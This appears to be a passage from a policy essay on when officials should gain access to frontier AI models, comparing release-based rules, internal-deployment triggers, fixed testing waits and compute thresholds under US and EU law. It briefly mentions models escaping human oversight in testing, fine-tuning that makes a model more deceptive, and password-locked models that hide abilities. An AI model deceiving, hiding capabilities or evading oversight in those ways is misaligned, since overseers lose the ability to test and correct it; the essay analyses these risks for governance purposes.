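### How many days officials miss

A rule that counts back from release leaves part of a model's working life unseen, and simple arithmetic gives the length of that part. Let G be the number of days from first internal use to the event that the rule counts back from, and let W be the access window in days. Then:

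unseen days of internal use = max(0, G − W)

The "max" makes the answer zero when the window is longer than the gap, because officials then get the model before staff have broad use of it. The table applies the formula to the invented timeline, where broad internal use starts on day 150.

| Rule | Counts back from | G | W | Access opens | Unseen days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned draft of the order | Partner release | 45 | 90 | Day 105 | 0 |
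| Executive Order 14409, at its maximum | Partner release | 45 | 30 | Day 165 | 15 |
| Warner's 21-day bill, broad reading | Partner release | 45 | 21 | Day 174 | 24 |
| AI Safety Board bill | Public release | 75 | 45 | Day 180 | 30 |
| Warner's 21-day bill, narrow reading | Public release | 75 | 21 | Day 204 | 54 |

The rows for the draft and the AI Safety Board bill assume the event shown. On that assumption, the board bill's window is 1.5 times as long as the order's, but it leaves twice as many days without government access. In Warner's other bill, the result can shift by 30 days depending on how an undefined phrase about commerce is read, which is longer than the window itself.

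Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least 42 days before it was announced, so government access starting 30 days before the announcement would have missed at least the first 12 days. GPT-4 was used internally for an estimated six months, so a 30-day rule would have missed about 150 of 180 days. Even a rule requiring access a year before release would never apply to a model that is never released, such as Model 2 under Anthropic's stated plans.

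These figures make the rules look better than they are, because they assume that the company grants the full window and that officials learn something on the first day. If a useful set of tests takes two weeks, the results arrive on day 179 of the order's schedule, when staff have been using the model for 29 days. The formula also counts every day equally, although the first days of internal use may be the most dangerous because staff and monitors know the model least well then.

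With a fixed window, if a company postpones a launch because a model seems too good at hacking but lets staff keep using it, G grows while W stays the same. Each day of delay before the window opens adds a day of internal use that officials don't see, and developers are most likely to delay the models that worry them most. The company can invite officials in early, as the order allows, but that access is voluntary. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by making internal use the trigger, as in the SAFE AI Act, which the next section covers.

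### Ways around a release date

The simplest way for a company to avoid a release trigger is to keep its strongest model for internal use and sell a weaker one. It might do this for purely commercial reasons, since a large model may be too expensive to offer to customers but still worth running to generate training data for a smaller one. Officials would then test the smaller model thoroughly but never examine the larger one, which staff use for research.

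A company can also argue about what counts as release. The FRONTIER Act's definition excludes access that a third party gets "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". The exclusion makes sense, because without it a developer would deploy its model just by hiring an outside safety tester. But early partners often use a model and evaluate it at the same time. A bank that uses a new model to look for security flaws in its own software also learns how well the model performs. If the developer may call that evaluation, much of a partner release could take place before the duty begins.

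Another difficulty is that the model may change after the handover, because post-training can continue until launch. Lawmakers could require the final weights, but the company would then have to stop improving the model during the window, which would be a greater burden the longer the window lasted. If lawmakers allowed small changes, someone would have to define which changes count as small. The FRONTIER Act leaves this to regulations defining "substantial modification", due within 180 days of enactment. Warner's 21-day bill has no equivalent test, so it is unclear whether an update to an existing model would start a new 21-day period.

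Regulators can take years to settle such terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

The institute was commenting on a proposal for a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. Warner's 21-day bill has the same weakness, since the model can go on sale on day 22 whether or not the NSA has finished. Without a rule allowing release after the deadline, though, a slow agency could hold back a product indefinitely, which would unintentionally turn an access law into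 a licensing law.

### The case for starting this late

Despite these gaps, a release date is easier to enforce than any earlier trigger because it is public. An official can prove a breach of a 21-day rule with little more than the launch date and the date the NSA received the model. Releases to partners are less visible, but they produce contracts and involve outsiders who could report them. The only evidence of when internal use began may be the company's own records.

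A release date is also easy to plan around, because a company that knows it must deliver a model 30 days before launch can schedule the handover. A directive that takes effect at once, like the one that arrived on Friday 12 June, is much harder to plan for. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models and lead developers to delay their own.

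Officials who test shortly before release also test something close to the product. The safeguards are in place by then, so officials can try to break the filters meant to stop criminals from misusing the model. The June dispute was about a weakness in such safeguards. A test of the weights during training could not have found it because the company had not yet built the safeguards.

Starting access shortly before release would also lead to far fewer handovers than a rule covering every exploratory model a company trains, and most of the extra handovers would be of little interest. A small testing staff could concentrate on the few models that outsiders will use, and fewer copies of valuable weights would leave the company. The executive order makes access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property and against untrustworthy insiders. Warner's access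 clause requires the weights themselves without setting comparable conditions, though the bill does provide for a secure environment for testing them.

The strength of this argument depends on which danger the access is meant to address. Executive Order 14409 is mainly about outsiders using AI to attack American networks. Unless they steal the model, they cannot use it before it is released, so a month's notice before partner release gives defenders time to find and patch weak points first. Warner's 21-day bill has a similar purpose, and would let operators of critical infrastructure test a new model against their own systems before the public gets it. Starting access just before release is sensible for this purpose, and the main question is whether three or four weeks is enough time for patching.

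The same schedule works poorly for harm that begins inside the company. On 16 September a coalition including ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Senate leaders after the summer's hacking incidents. It called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally", and for mandatory, independent auditing. The incidents included models that escaped human oversight during testing. Access that begins 30 days before partner release would have come too late to prevent an accident in an evaluation held months earlier.

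## Access that begins when a model is first used internally

If officials received a working copy of a model on the day its developer's staff began to use it, the unseen days in the previous section's formula would fall to zero, however long the company delayed release. Officials would also get models like Anthropic's Model 2, which may never have a release date to count back from. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use, and it includes Claude Mythos among its examples.

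California and New York have laws on internal use, but those laws don't give either state access to the model. European law might go further, depending on how courts interpret a few phrases. Tying access to internal use is difficult partly because internal use, unlike a product launch, usually has no specific date.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a report on a new frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party, but not while only its own staff use it.

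The law covers internal use through the safety framework that each of these companies must write, publish and follow. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The company designs these procedures itself. California can seek a civil penalty if the company ignores its framework, but no official examines the model before extensive internal use begins.

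The state learns about the company's assessments afterwards, from the periodic summaries sent confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. On the invented timeline, a company that files a quarterly summary on day 149, just before broad internal use, would file the next one around day 240, after public release. The entire period of broad internal use could therefore fall between two reports. Companies must report serious incidents sooner, within 15 days, but the state still learns of them only after they happen.

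New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. According to Kwon and Casper, however, New York's law allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident, requires developers to register with the state and has a limited geographic scope, while California's protects whistleblowers.

Neither law defines "extensively". A company could say it is using a model extensively once it opens the model to all staff, once the model starts writing production code, or only once most teams have stopped using the previous model. Each reading is defensible, and the resulting dates could be weeks apart. The vagueness does limited harm while the word governs only a company's own procedure. It would matter much more in a law on mandatory access, because a company facing daily fines would need to know when its duty began, and officials would need to be able to prove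 that date.

The two laws also don't specify which changes to a model require a new disclosure between reports. A company could report on a model in January, retrain it heavily in February and wait until April to describe the result. Some of these gaps might close as California implements its law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI governance well beyond California. But even a strict definition of "extensively" would only improve companies' disclosures, and the state would need a new power to get access to the model itself.

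### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

The EU's AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers it and examines four routes by which it might. The most direct starts from Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to providers "putting into service AI systems" in the Union, wherever they are based.

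Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as the supply of a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Act does not define "supply". Other EU product laws use the word to mean making something available, so Pistillo infers that a company can supply a system to itself by giving its staff access. If he is right, a coding assistant that a developer builds for its own engineers in the EU comes under the Act on the day they first use it.

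That settles the status of the assistant but not of the model inside it. The Act distinguishes between an AI system, such as a chatbot or coding tool, and the general-purpose model that runs it. Its duties to evaluate frontier models and reduce their "systemic" risks concern the model, and Article 2(1)(a) applies to models when a provider places them on the market, without mentioning putting them into service. The argument for covering frontier models used only by staff therefore depends on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

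Recital 97 also contains probably the best argument against coverage. It exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and that do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts a company's expense claims easily fits the exemption, but one that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot probably doesn't, because the product depends on that work. A model that helps to develop its successor is harder to classify, since the product it contributes to may not exist for months and may never go on sale.

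Location is another problem, because Article 3(11) requires own use "in the Union" and the leading American developers do much of their work in the United States. Two of Pistillo's other routes might help, because the Act also applies to deployers established or located in the Union, and to some foreign companies when people use a system's output there. The output route would be very broad, since code that an internal model writes in San Francisco can end up in software that Europeans use. A court might hesitate to apply European law to the model on that basis.

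Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A developer could argue that together these exemptions cover almost anything it does with an unreleased model.

Pistillo reconciles the exemptions with the rest of the Act by reading them as covering different cases. In his view, Article 2(8) covers work before internal use, and once internal use has begun, Article 2(6) exempts only models built and used purely for scientific research. A general-purpose model that helps with both research and production code would fail the "sole purpose" test. This argument is persuasive for a company's everyday coding model but weaker for a model that only research staff use, which is the kind that matters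 most for AI research automation.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, through an interface or other technical means, in order to evaluate it. But if the Act does not cover a model that only the developer's staff use, the Commission presumably can't request access to it. California and New York have no equivalent power.

Some duties start earlier for models that a company intends to sell, but Pistillo warns against confusing these duties with coverage of purely internal models. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and to go ahead with a model's development, release or use only if they judge those risks acceptable. The risks include a model's ability to automate AI research. Serious incident reporting also applies throughout the lifecycle.

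The detailed Model Report, however, isn't due until the company places the model on the market. It must cover the model's past uses and the company's plans for developing it further over the next six months. Kwon and Casper note that before the report is due, the main document about an internal system is the company's general safety framework. The European AI Office would therefore read about internal use after most of it had happened. The company also decides which later changes are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

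### The SAFE AI Act

The clearest American attempt to make access begin earlier is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency among the duties the bill would impose. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and the government would have emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

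Early reports on the bill describe government tests before both internal and external deployment. That would make the bill the first federal proposal discussed here to tie compulsory testing directly to internal use. The sponsors' announcement is less specific. Maloy wants companies to show that they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use", and wants outsiders to check the work. That phrase could cover a model that several thousand engineers use every day, but a company could equally argue that it refers to use by customers.

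Beyer described the outline as a blueprint on which the sponsors were still seeking advice. The final text will have to define internal deployment, exempt some amount of testing and settle what happens when a model changes. The emergency power makes the definition more important. If a company hands over a model at the start of internal use, the government might shut the model down before the company has earned anything from it. The company would therefore have a strong reason to argue that internal use had not yet begun.

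The bill would let states adopt stronger protections, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Other federal drafts would override state law. Brad Carson of ARI said one of them, the Great American AI Act, would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling", according to a Roll Call story reposted by ArcaMax. If Congress overrode state laws without adding a duty on internal use, California could stop receiving the summaries it now gets, and officials would know less about internal models than they do today.

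### Why internal use has no launch day

The invented timeline has broad internal use starting on day 150, but in reality internal use starts more gradually. Suppose ten researchers load the first useful checkpoint on day 90 to see what it can do. By day 110, one of them is using it to fix bugs in the training code because it is better at this than the older model. On day 130, the post-training team of about 200 people has it in its coding tools. The company then opens it to 3,000 employees on day 150. The model has been doing useful work since day 110, but there was no clear launch before day 150, and a lawyer could argue that internal use began on any of the four dates.

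Testing is hard to separate from internal use. The obvious way to test whether a model is good at AI research is to have it do some, and if the work is good, the company will want to keep it. A ban on internal use without an exemption for testing would prevent the evaluations the law is meant to encourage. But if the exemption is broad, much of a company's research could pass as evaluation.

A law also has to settle what counts as the same model. Products tend to have stable versions because customers complain when something they rely on changes. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems face less of this pressure, so a company can keep fine-tuning them on its own data, connect them to one another and split off variants. If a company fine-tunes its internal model every night on the previous day's work, it will produce 75 sets of weights over the 75 days between broad internal use and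 public release. If each set counts as a new model, the law requires 75 handovers. If they all count as one model, a single handover on day 150 satisfies the law, and officials are soon studying a version that nobody uses.

Lawmakers could define the start of internal use by what the model does, by how much it is used, or by a waiting period after each checkpoint. Nightly fine-tuning complicates each definition in a different way.

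### Drawing the line by function

Under a functional test, government access would begin when a model starts doing a certain kind of work. This fits the purpose of the law well, because the danger of internal use comes from what the model can use and influence. Ten people letting a model change the company's security settings may create more risk than a thousand asking it to tidy up their emails.

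The vaguest version of this rule would begin access once the company "relies" on the model. Reliance is a matter of degree, and a company might not know how much it relies on a model until the model breaks. One piece of evidence is the share of accepted code that the model wrote, but someone would still have to choose the percentage at which access begins.

A model's access to sensitive systems makes a better trigger. A company's computers already control who may change production code, start a training run, or read customer data and model weights. When an administrator gives a model one of these permissions, the system normally records the date. A statute could list the permissions and require government access once a model first receives any of them. The company would know in advance that it was about to trigger the requirement, and an inspector who could see the permission records could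 check afterwards.

Companies could still work around such a list. An employee can copy code written by an unapproved model into the production system by hand. An old model with full permissions could also pass difficult work to a new model that officially has none. A useful statute would have to count this indirect access, which would require records of which model produced which work. Companies may not keep these records in a usable form.

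Many proponents of early access worry most about AI research automation, but it is probably the hardest use to separate from exempt work. A company that asks a new checkpoint to suggest improvements to its own training is testing the checkpoint, developing it and using it for AI research at once. European law currently makes the problem worse, because the research exemption in Article 2(6) favours the use that a rule on AI research automation would target. Lawmakers might do better with a narrower trigger, such as starting the duty when a model generates training data for another model, or when it can launch experiments above a certain size without a person approving each one.

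If a company fine-tunes a model every night, a permission test works well only for the first version. Administrators usually give permissions to an account or a tool, and the company can replace the model behind it without changing those permissions. The duty would begin when the first version gets access to production code, and the next 74 versions would inherit that access without triggering a new handover. The statute would need a separate rule for updates, such as requiring a new handover whenever the model gains another listed permission or improves by a set amount on an agreed test.

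### Drawing the line by counting

A mechanical test would use a number instead of judgement. The simplest would count users, with a threshold of, say, 100 employees with access. Officials could check the count against account records, and a company could not easily claim to have misunderstood the rule. But models increasingly work as agents, and one engineer can run several hundred copies overnight. A small team could therefore get more work out of a model than an entire company did a few years ago, without reaching 100 users.

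Counting the computing power spent on running the model, known as inference compute, would capture those agents. Lawmakers could set the limit as a share of the computing power that went into pre-training. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Running the model on T tokens takes about 2 × N × T operations. Dividing one by the other gives:

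internal use as a share of pre-training = T ÷ (3 × D)

The model's size cancels out of the calculation. Suppose the company trained on 30 trillion tokens and the law sets the limit at 1%. The duty then begins once the model has processed 0.9 trillion tokens. If 3,000 employees and their agents each get through 10 million tokens a day, they reach the limit in 30 days, and officials receive the model on day 180 of the hypothetical timeline. These numbers are made up, but any cumulative limit has the same weakness, because some use must happen before officials see anything. Lawmakers could lower the limit, but then large safety tests might reach it before staff had used the model at all.

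Lawmakers would also have to decide whether reinforcement learning counts as internal use. During this stage of training, a model produces large amounts of text and code, which the company scores and uses to adjust the weights. Counting this as internal use may start the duty to provide access well before any employee uses the model. But exempting it could let a company avoid the duty by giving the model real tasks from its own codebase, keeping the useful answers and classifying the work as training.

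If a company fine-tunes its model every night, a limit that applies separately to each set of weights would never take effect. Each version in the example processes 30 billion tokens, about 3% of the limit, before the next one replaces it. The company could run the model at full capacity for years without having to give the government a copy. Counting tokens across the whole family of versions would fix this, but it again raises the question of which versions belong to a family. The total would also only show when the family first crossed the limit, so officials would still need a rule for later updates.

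### Drawing the line with a fixed wait

A fixed waiting period bans all use of a model except testing until a set number of days has passed, so the rule doesn't have to define how much use is too much. Anna Wang (2026) proposes such a rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer regularly saves checkpoints during training and sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, for each checkpoint it might want to use. It then tests the checkpoint for X days before staff may use it broadly for other work. A legislature would set X, starting at 10 calendar days and perhaps rising to 90.

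Wang expects the wait to grow because more capable models may have faults that short tests miss. Her examples are problems that appear when many copies of a model work together, a task runs for a long time, or a model has a memory. Training can continue during the wait. Wang considered blocking the next checkpoint's training too, but thought developers would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. She also worried about an "overhang", in which better training methods accumulate during the delay and then produce a sudden jump.

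The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, such as a harmful model already causing damage, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for use against that incident.

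The table applies different waiting periods to the invented timeline and shows the first day staff could use a checkpoint, assuming the company files the hash on the day it saves the weights.

| Checkpoint saved | 10-day wait | 28-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 90, first one worth testing | Day 100 | Day 118 | Day 180 |
| Day 120, end of pre-training | Day 130 | Day 148 | Day 210 |
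| Day 150, version meant for all staff | Day 160 | Day 178 | Day 240 |

A ten-day wait would be a small burden on the company, but it is a short time for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The same survey reports that METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, shared preliminary results on 1 August and spent three weeks on active evaluation. A ten-day wait would have ended on 20 July, 12 days before METR shared those results.

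A 90-day wait would leave plenty of time for tests, but the version meant for all staff would not become available to them until day 240, 15 days after the planned public release. Unless the law applied the same wait to releases, customers could get the model before the developer's staff did, and staff could avoid the wait by using the public version.

Wang's rule handles nightly fine-tuning better than the other two approaches. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the company can't present tonight's version as last week's. If each version has to wait ten days, staff still get a new one every morning, but it is always ten days old. The company loses those ten days once rather than with every update. Testers, however, would have ten versions waiting at any time under a ten-day rule and 90 under a 90-day rule, so they would have to test a sample thoroughly and look for signs that the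 others differ.

The coverage rule also deals with gradual improvement. It compares a new checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait, so small gains add up. If the model gains half a point a night on some test and the law treats ten points as substantial, the company must start a new wait after 20 nights. However, the comparison only measures capability. A night of fine-tuning could make a model more deceptive, or remove its refusals, without making it more capable. If the model's family is not under the rule at the time, the company could give that version to staff without a wait.

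A hash also proves only that particular weights existed on the day of filing, not what they can do or whether anyone tested them. A company could file the hash of every checkpoint from day 90 onwards, do very little testing, and pick whichever version it liked once the wait was over. The auditor can't tell from the list of hashes whether staff are secretly using an unlisted checkpoint. Checking that would require access to the company's computers.

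Wang's proposal delays internal use but doesn't give the government access to the model. A statute could also require the developer to deliver the weights, or a secure connection to them, along with the hash. Officials would then have at least X days to test any covered checkpoint they chose before the developer could use it internally. Based on the 20-business-day figure, X should probably be at least 28 calendar days for this purpose.

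The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has briefly suggested a much longer lag with a narrower scope. In the version Wang quotes, only models trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research, though staff could use newer models for other work. This is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next, so the lag would be useful even if nobody tested the models during it. The rule combines a fixed wait with a limit on how models are used, so it requires deciding what counts as AI research. That is difficult because much of the ordinary coding at an AI company supports such research in some way.

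The lag also depends heavily on the meaning of "trained". Under a nine-month lag, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff got on 24 February 2026 would have become available for AI research by 24 November. The final version, which could date from as late as the announcement on 7 April, might have had to wait until 7 January 2027. The difference is much larger for a model that the company fine-tunes every night. If the nine months restart with each change, no current version ever qualifies, and the company has to keep a copy unchanged for nine months before using it for AI research. If they run from the original training, a nine-month-old model qualifies even with last night's improvements, so the lag achieves very little.

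Freezing a copy is easy to verify with a hash, but it would put the company at a disadvantage. Its researchers would work with a model nine months behind its best one, while competitors in countries without the rule could use their best models.

A long waiting period also means the company must hand over the model earlier in its development. If staff are to start using a checkpoint on day 150 under a 90-day rule, the company has to file it on day 60, which is halfway through pre-training and 30 days before there is a checkpoint worth testing.

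## Access that begins during training

A long waiting period indirectly moves the trigger for access into training. Lawmakers could also set it there explicitly, by requiring notice of any training run that will use more than a set amount of computing power or by letting officials test checkpoints during the run. Governments in the United States and Europe have tried requiring notice. No US law now in force clearly compels a company to hand over a partially trained model, and it is uncertain whether European law does.

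### The 2023 reporting order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). For models that learned mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president demand information from industry.

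The reports covered planned and ongoing training, the security around it, who held the weights, and the results of the company's own tests for dangerous behaviour. Officials therefore got notice and documents, but not a working copy of the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter and having them cover training planned for the next six months, so officials could have learned of a training run well before day 0. The department had not finalised that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

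California still uses the same number, but to define whom its law covers. SB 53 applies to any person who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a model using more than 10^26 operations, as the National Law Review explains. A company that starts such a run doesn't have to tell the state that it has started.

### The European duty to notify

The EU's AI Act has a notification requirement in force, with a compute threshold ten times lower. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

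A company usually learns that its model will meet the threshold before the model does so. Companies reserve chips months ahead, so they know roughly how large a run will be. According to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, training a large model "takes considerable planning". A company with a firm plan for a run far above 10^25 should therefore probably notify before day 0. It can use the notice to argue that its model is far less advanced than the leading models and should be exempt from the extra duties. If the Commission disagrees, those duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

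Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle also has a defined beginning, "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted by PPC Land. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says that anything the same company later does to the model is part of the same life cycle and never creates a new model. This settles the problem of nightly fine-tuning, but it is rather generous to developers, who could keep training a model for a year and make it far more capable without owing a second notice, provided they built on the same original run.

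It's much less clear what the European AI Office may demand before the model reaches the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must keep technical documentation, including details of the training process, and give it to the office on request. They must also assess risks from a model's development and use. These duties seem to apply during training, because the model's life cycle starts on day 0.

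On the other hand, the Commission's FAQ ties the obligations to companies that place a model on the Union market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Article 92, which lets the Commission request access to evaluate a model, doesn't mention unfinished checkpoints. The guidelines encourage companies to cooperate informally with the office during training, which suggests that the Commission isn't relying on a power to compel them. A company that plans to sell in Europe should expect to notify the office during training and perhaps provide some documents. If the office demanded a checkpoint on day 90 of training, the company would have a reasonable argument for refusing, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

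### When a run crosses each line

The previous section's rule of thumb, that pre-training takes 6 × N × D operations, shows when a run crosses each threshold. According to *scaling laws as governance clocks*, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights (N) and trained on 300 billion tokens (D). Its pre-training therefore took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the European threshold.

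The table shows two hypothetical runs that follow the timeline's 120 days of pre-training. Each performs a constant number of operations per day during pre-training. Reinforcement learning starts on day 120 and uses a third as many operations per day.

| | Larger run | Smaller run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token (N) | 1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 30 trillion | 30 trillion |
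| Pre-training operations | 1.8 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Operations per day | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^23 |
| Crosses 10^25 | Day 7 | Day 14 |
| Crosses 10^26 | Day 67 | Day 160, if reinforcement learning counts |

The larger run crosses both thresholds before day 90, when the first checkpoint worth testing exists. Notifying officials when the run crosses a threshold would still be useful, since they would have at least three weeks to prepare.

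The smaller run ends pre-training 10% short of 10^26 operations and reaches the threshold 40 days into reinforcement learning, when staff have already had the model for ten days. If the law counted only pre-training, the model would never reach the threshold. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes. But the rule of thumb doesn't fit reinforcement learning well. Each token the model writes takes about 2 × N operations, even in answers that the company throws away, and the answers it learns from take more. Two honest engineers could produce different totals for the same run, and near the threshold the difference would decide whether the law applies.

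### Why computing power tracks ability less well

A compute threshold rests on the assumption that dangerous models take a lot of compute to train. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that many had used "considerably less" and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

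*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the total includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that "most" does not rule out higher totals for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable. Even so, if the 2023 order had survived, it would have missed most of a leading developer's releases in 2026. The models below the threshold also fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, regardless of their capabilities.

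The main reason is better training methods. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), an outside study, estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that requires 10^26 operations today would need 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and would drop below the European threshold after about 15 months. More capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold every year.

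Reinforcement learning weakens the link further. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen and reflects only the first stage of training. But they score 127 and 142.5 on a broad capability scale that Anthropic uses, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The later o3 scores 149 at roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

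Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pre-training strength, although almost three years separate them. According to Epoch AI, its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that laboratories turned to reasoning models. A law that counts all training would include the operations spent on reinforcement learning, but it would give each one the same weight as a pre-training operation, even if the reinforcement learning operation improved the model's abilities much more.

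Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher", causes a third kind of undercounting. Suppose the trillion-weight model from the table generates 10 trillion tokens and a student with 100 billion weights trains on them. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European line, but generating the text takes 2 × 10^25, which is above it. Under the AI Act's preamble, generating synthetic data counts, so the student is covered. It would not be covered by a rule that counted only its own training. Neither figure includes the 1.8 × 10^26 operations used to train the teacher, though the student's ability depends on them.

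Lowering the threshold would also bring in models that nobody is worried about. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that such forecasts may be somewhat high, since they rely on public estimates of training compute. Regulators would still have to weigh efficiency gains, which are a reason to lower the threshold, against cheaper chips, which are a reason to raise it because they let more companies cross it.

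Compute still has a practical advantage over most alternatives, because a company knows how much it will use before training begins. The California Department of Technology, which reviews the state's definitions every year, must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A definition based on a model's abilities fails the first criterion, because nobody can test those abilities before the model is trained.

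*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute to pick out models for notice and further scrutiny, and other measures to decide what happens next. That advice remains sound if the threshold is low and the duty is light, since filling in a short form about an unremarkable model takes little effort. If crossing the threshold also gave officials a right to test the model, it would matter far more when the threshold caught unremarkable models or missed capable ones. The EU has a partial remedy because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, but somebody has to notice those capabilities first.

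### Making a checkpoint testable

Testing the model itself avoids guessing its abilities from its budget. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) made the nearest American proposal, recommending compulsory independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". The recommendation isn't law, and independent testers rather than officials would do the work. It also doesn't specify what they would test during training, and a raw checkpoint is harder to examine than a finished product.

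To run a checkpoint, testers need the weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and software that matches the model's design. They copy these to separate chips so that the training run can continue. At this stage the model only continues the text it is given. It may follow a question about a virus with an answer or with more questions about viruses, because both are common on the internet.

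Engineers adjust a model's weights in fairly large steps for most of pre-training and shrink the steps towards the end, which usually improves the model noticeably. A checkpoint from the middle hasn't had this "cool-down", so testers who want to assess the model fairly have to copy the checkpoint and give the copy a short cool-down. The choice of data for the cool-down can change the result a good deal. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that finishing its smallest model on selected data improved its score on school mathematics problems by 24%, while the largest model hardly benefited.

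Next, testers fine-tune the copy on thousands of example questions and answers so that it follows instructions. For hacking or research tasks, they must also connect it to tools, such as a command line, and let it work in many steps. A model that has never practised using tools will fail at this for simple reasons, such as getting the format of a command wrong or stopping halfway through.

Some evidence suggests that modest fine-tuning can bring out abilities a model already has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password. These models resemble a training checkpoint whose skills are present but hard to reach. The experiment can't show how to measure skills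 that a model will acquire only later in training.

All this work requires engineers who know the model. Officials could do it alone only if the company gave them its training code and recipes, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. The company would probably prepare the copy itself, and officials would test it. They would have to trust that the company had made a serious effort, because poor fine-tuning can make a dangerous model look harmless.

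### What a checkpoint can and cannot predict

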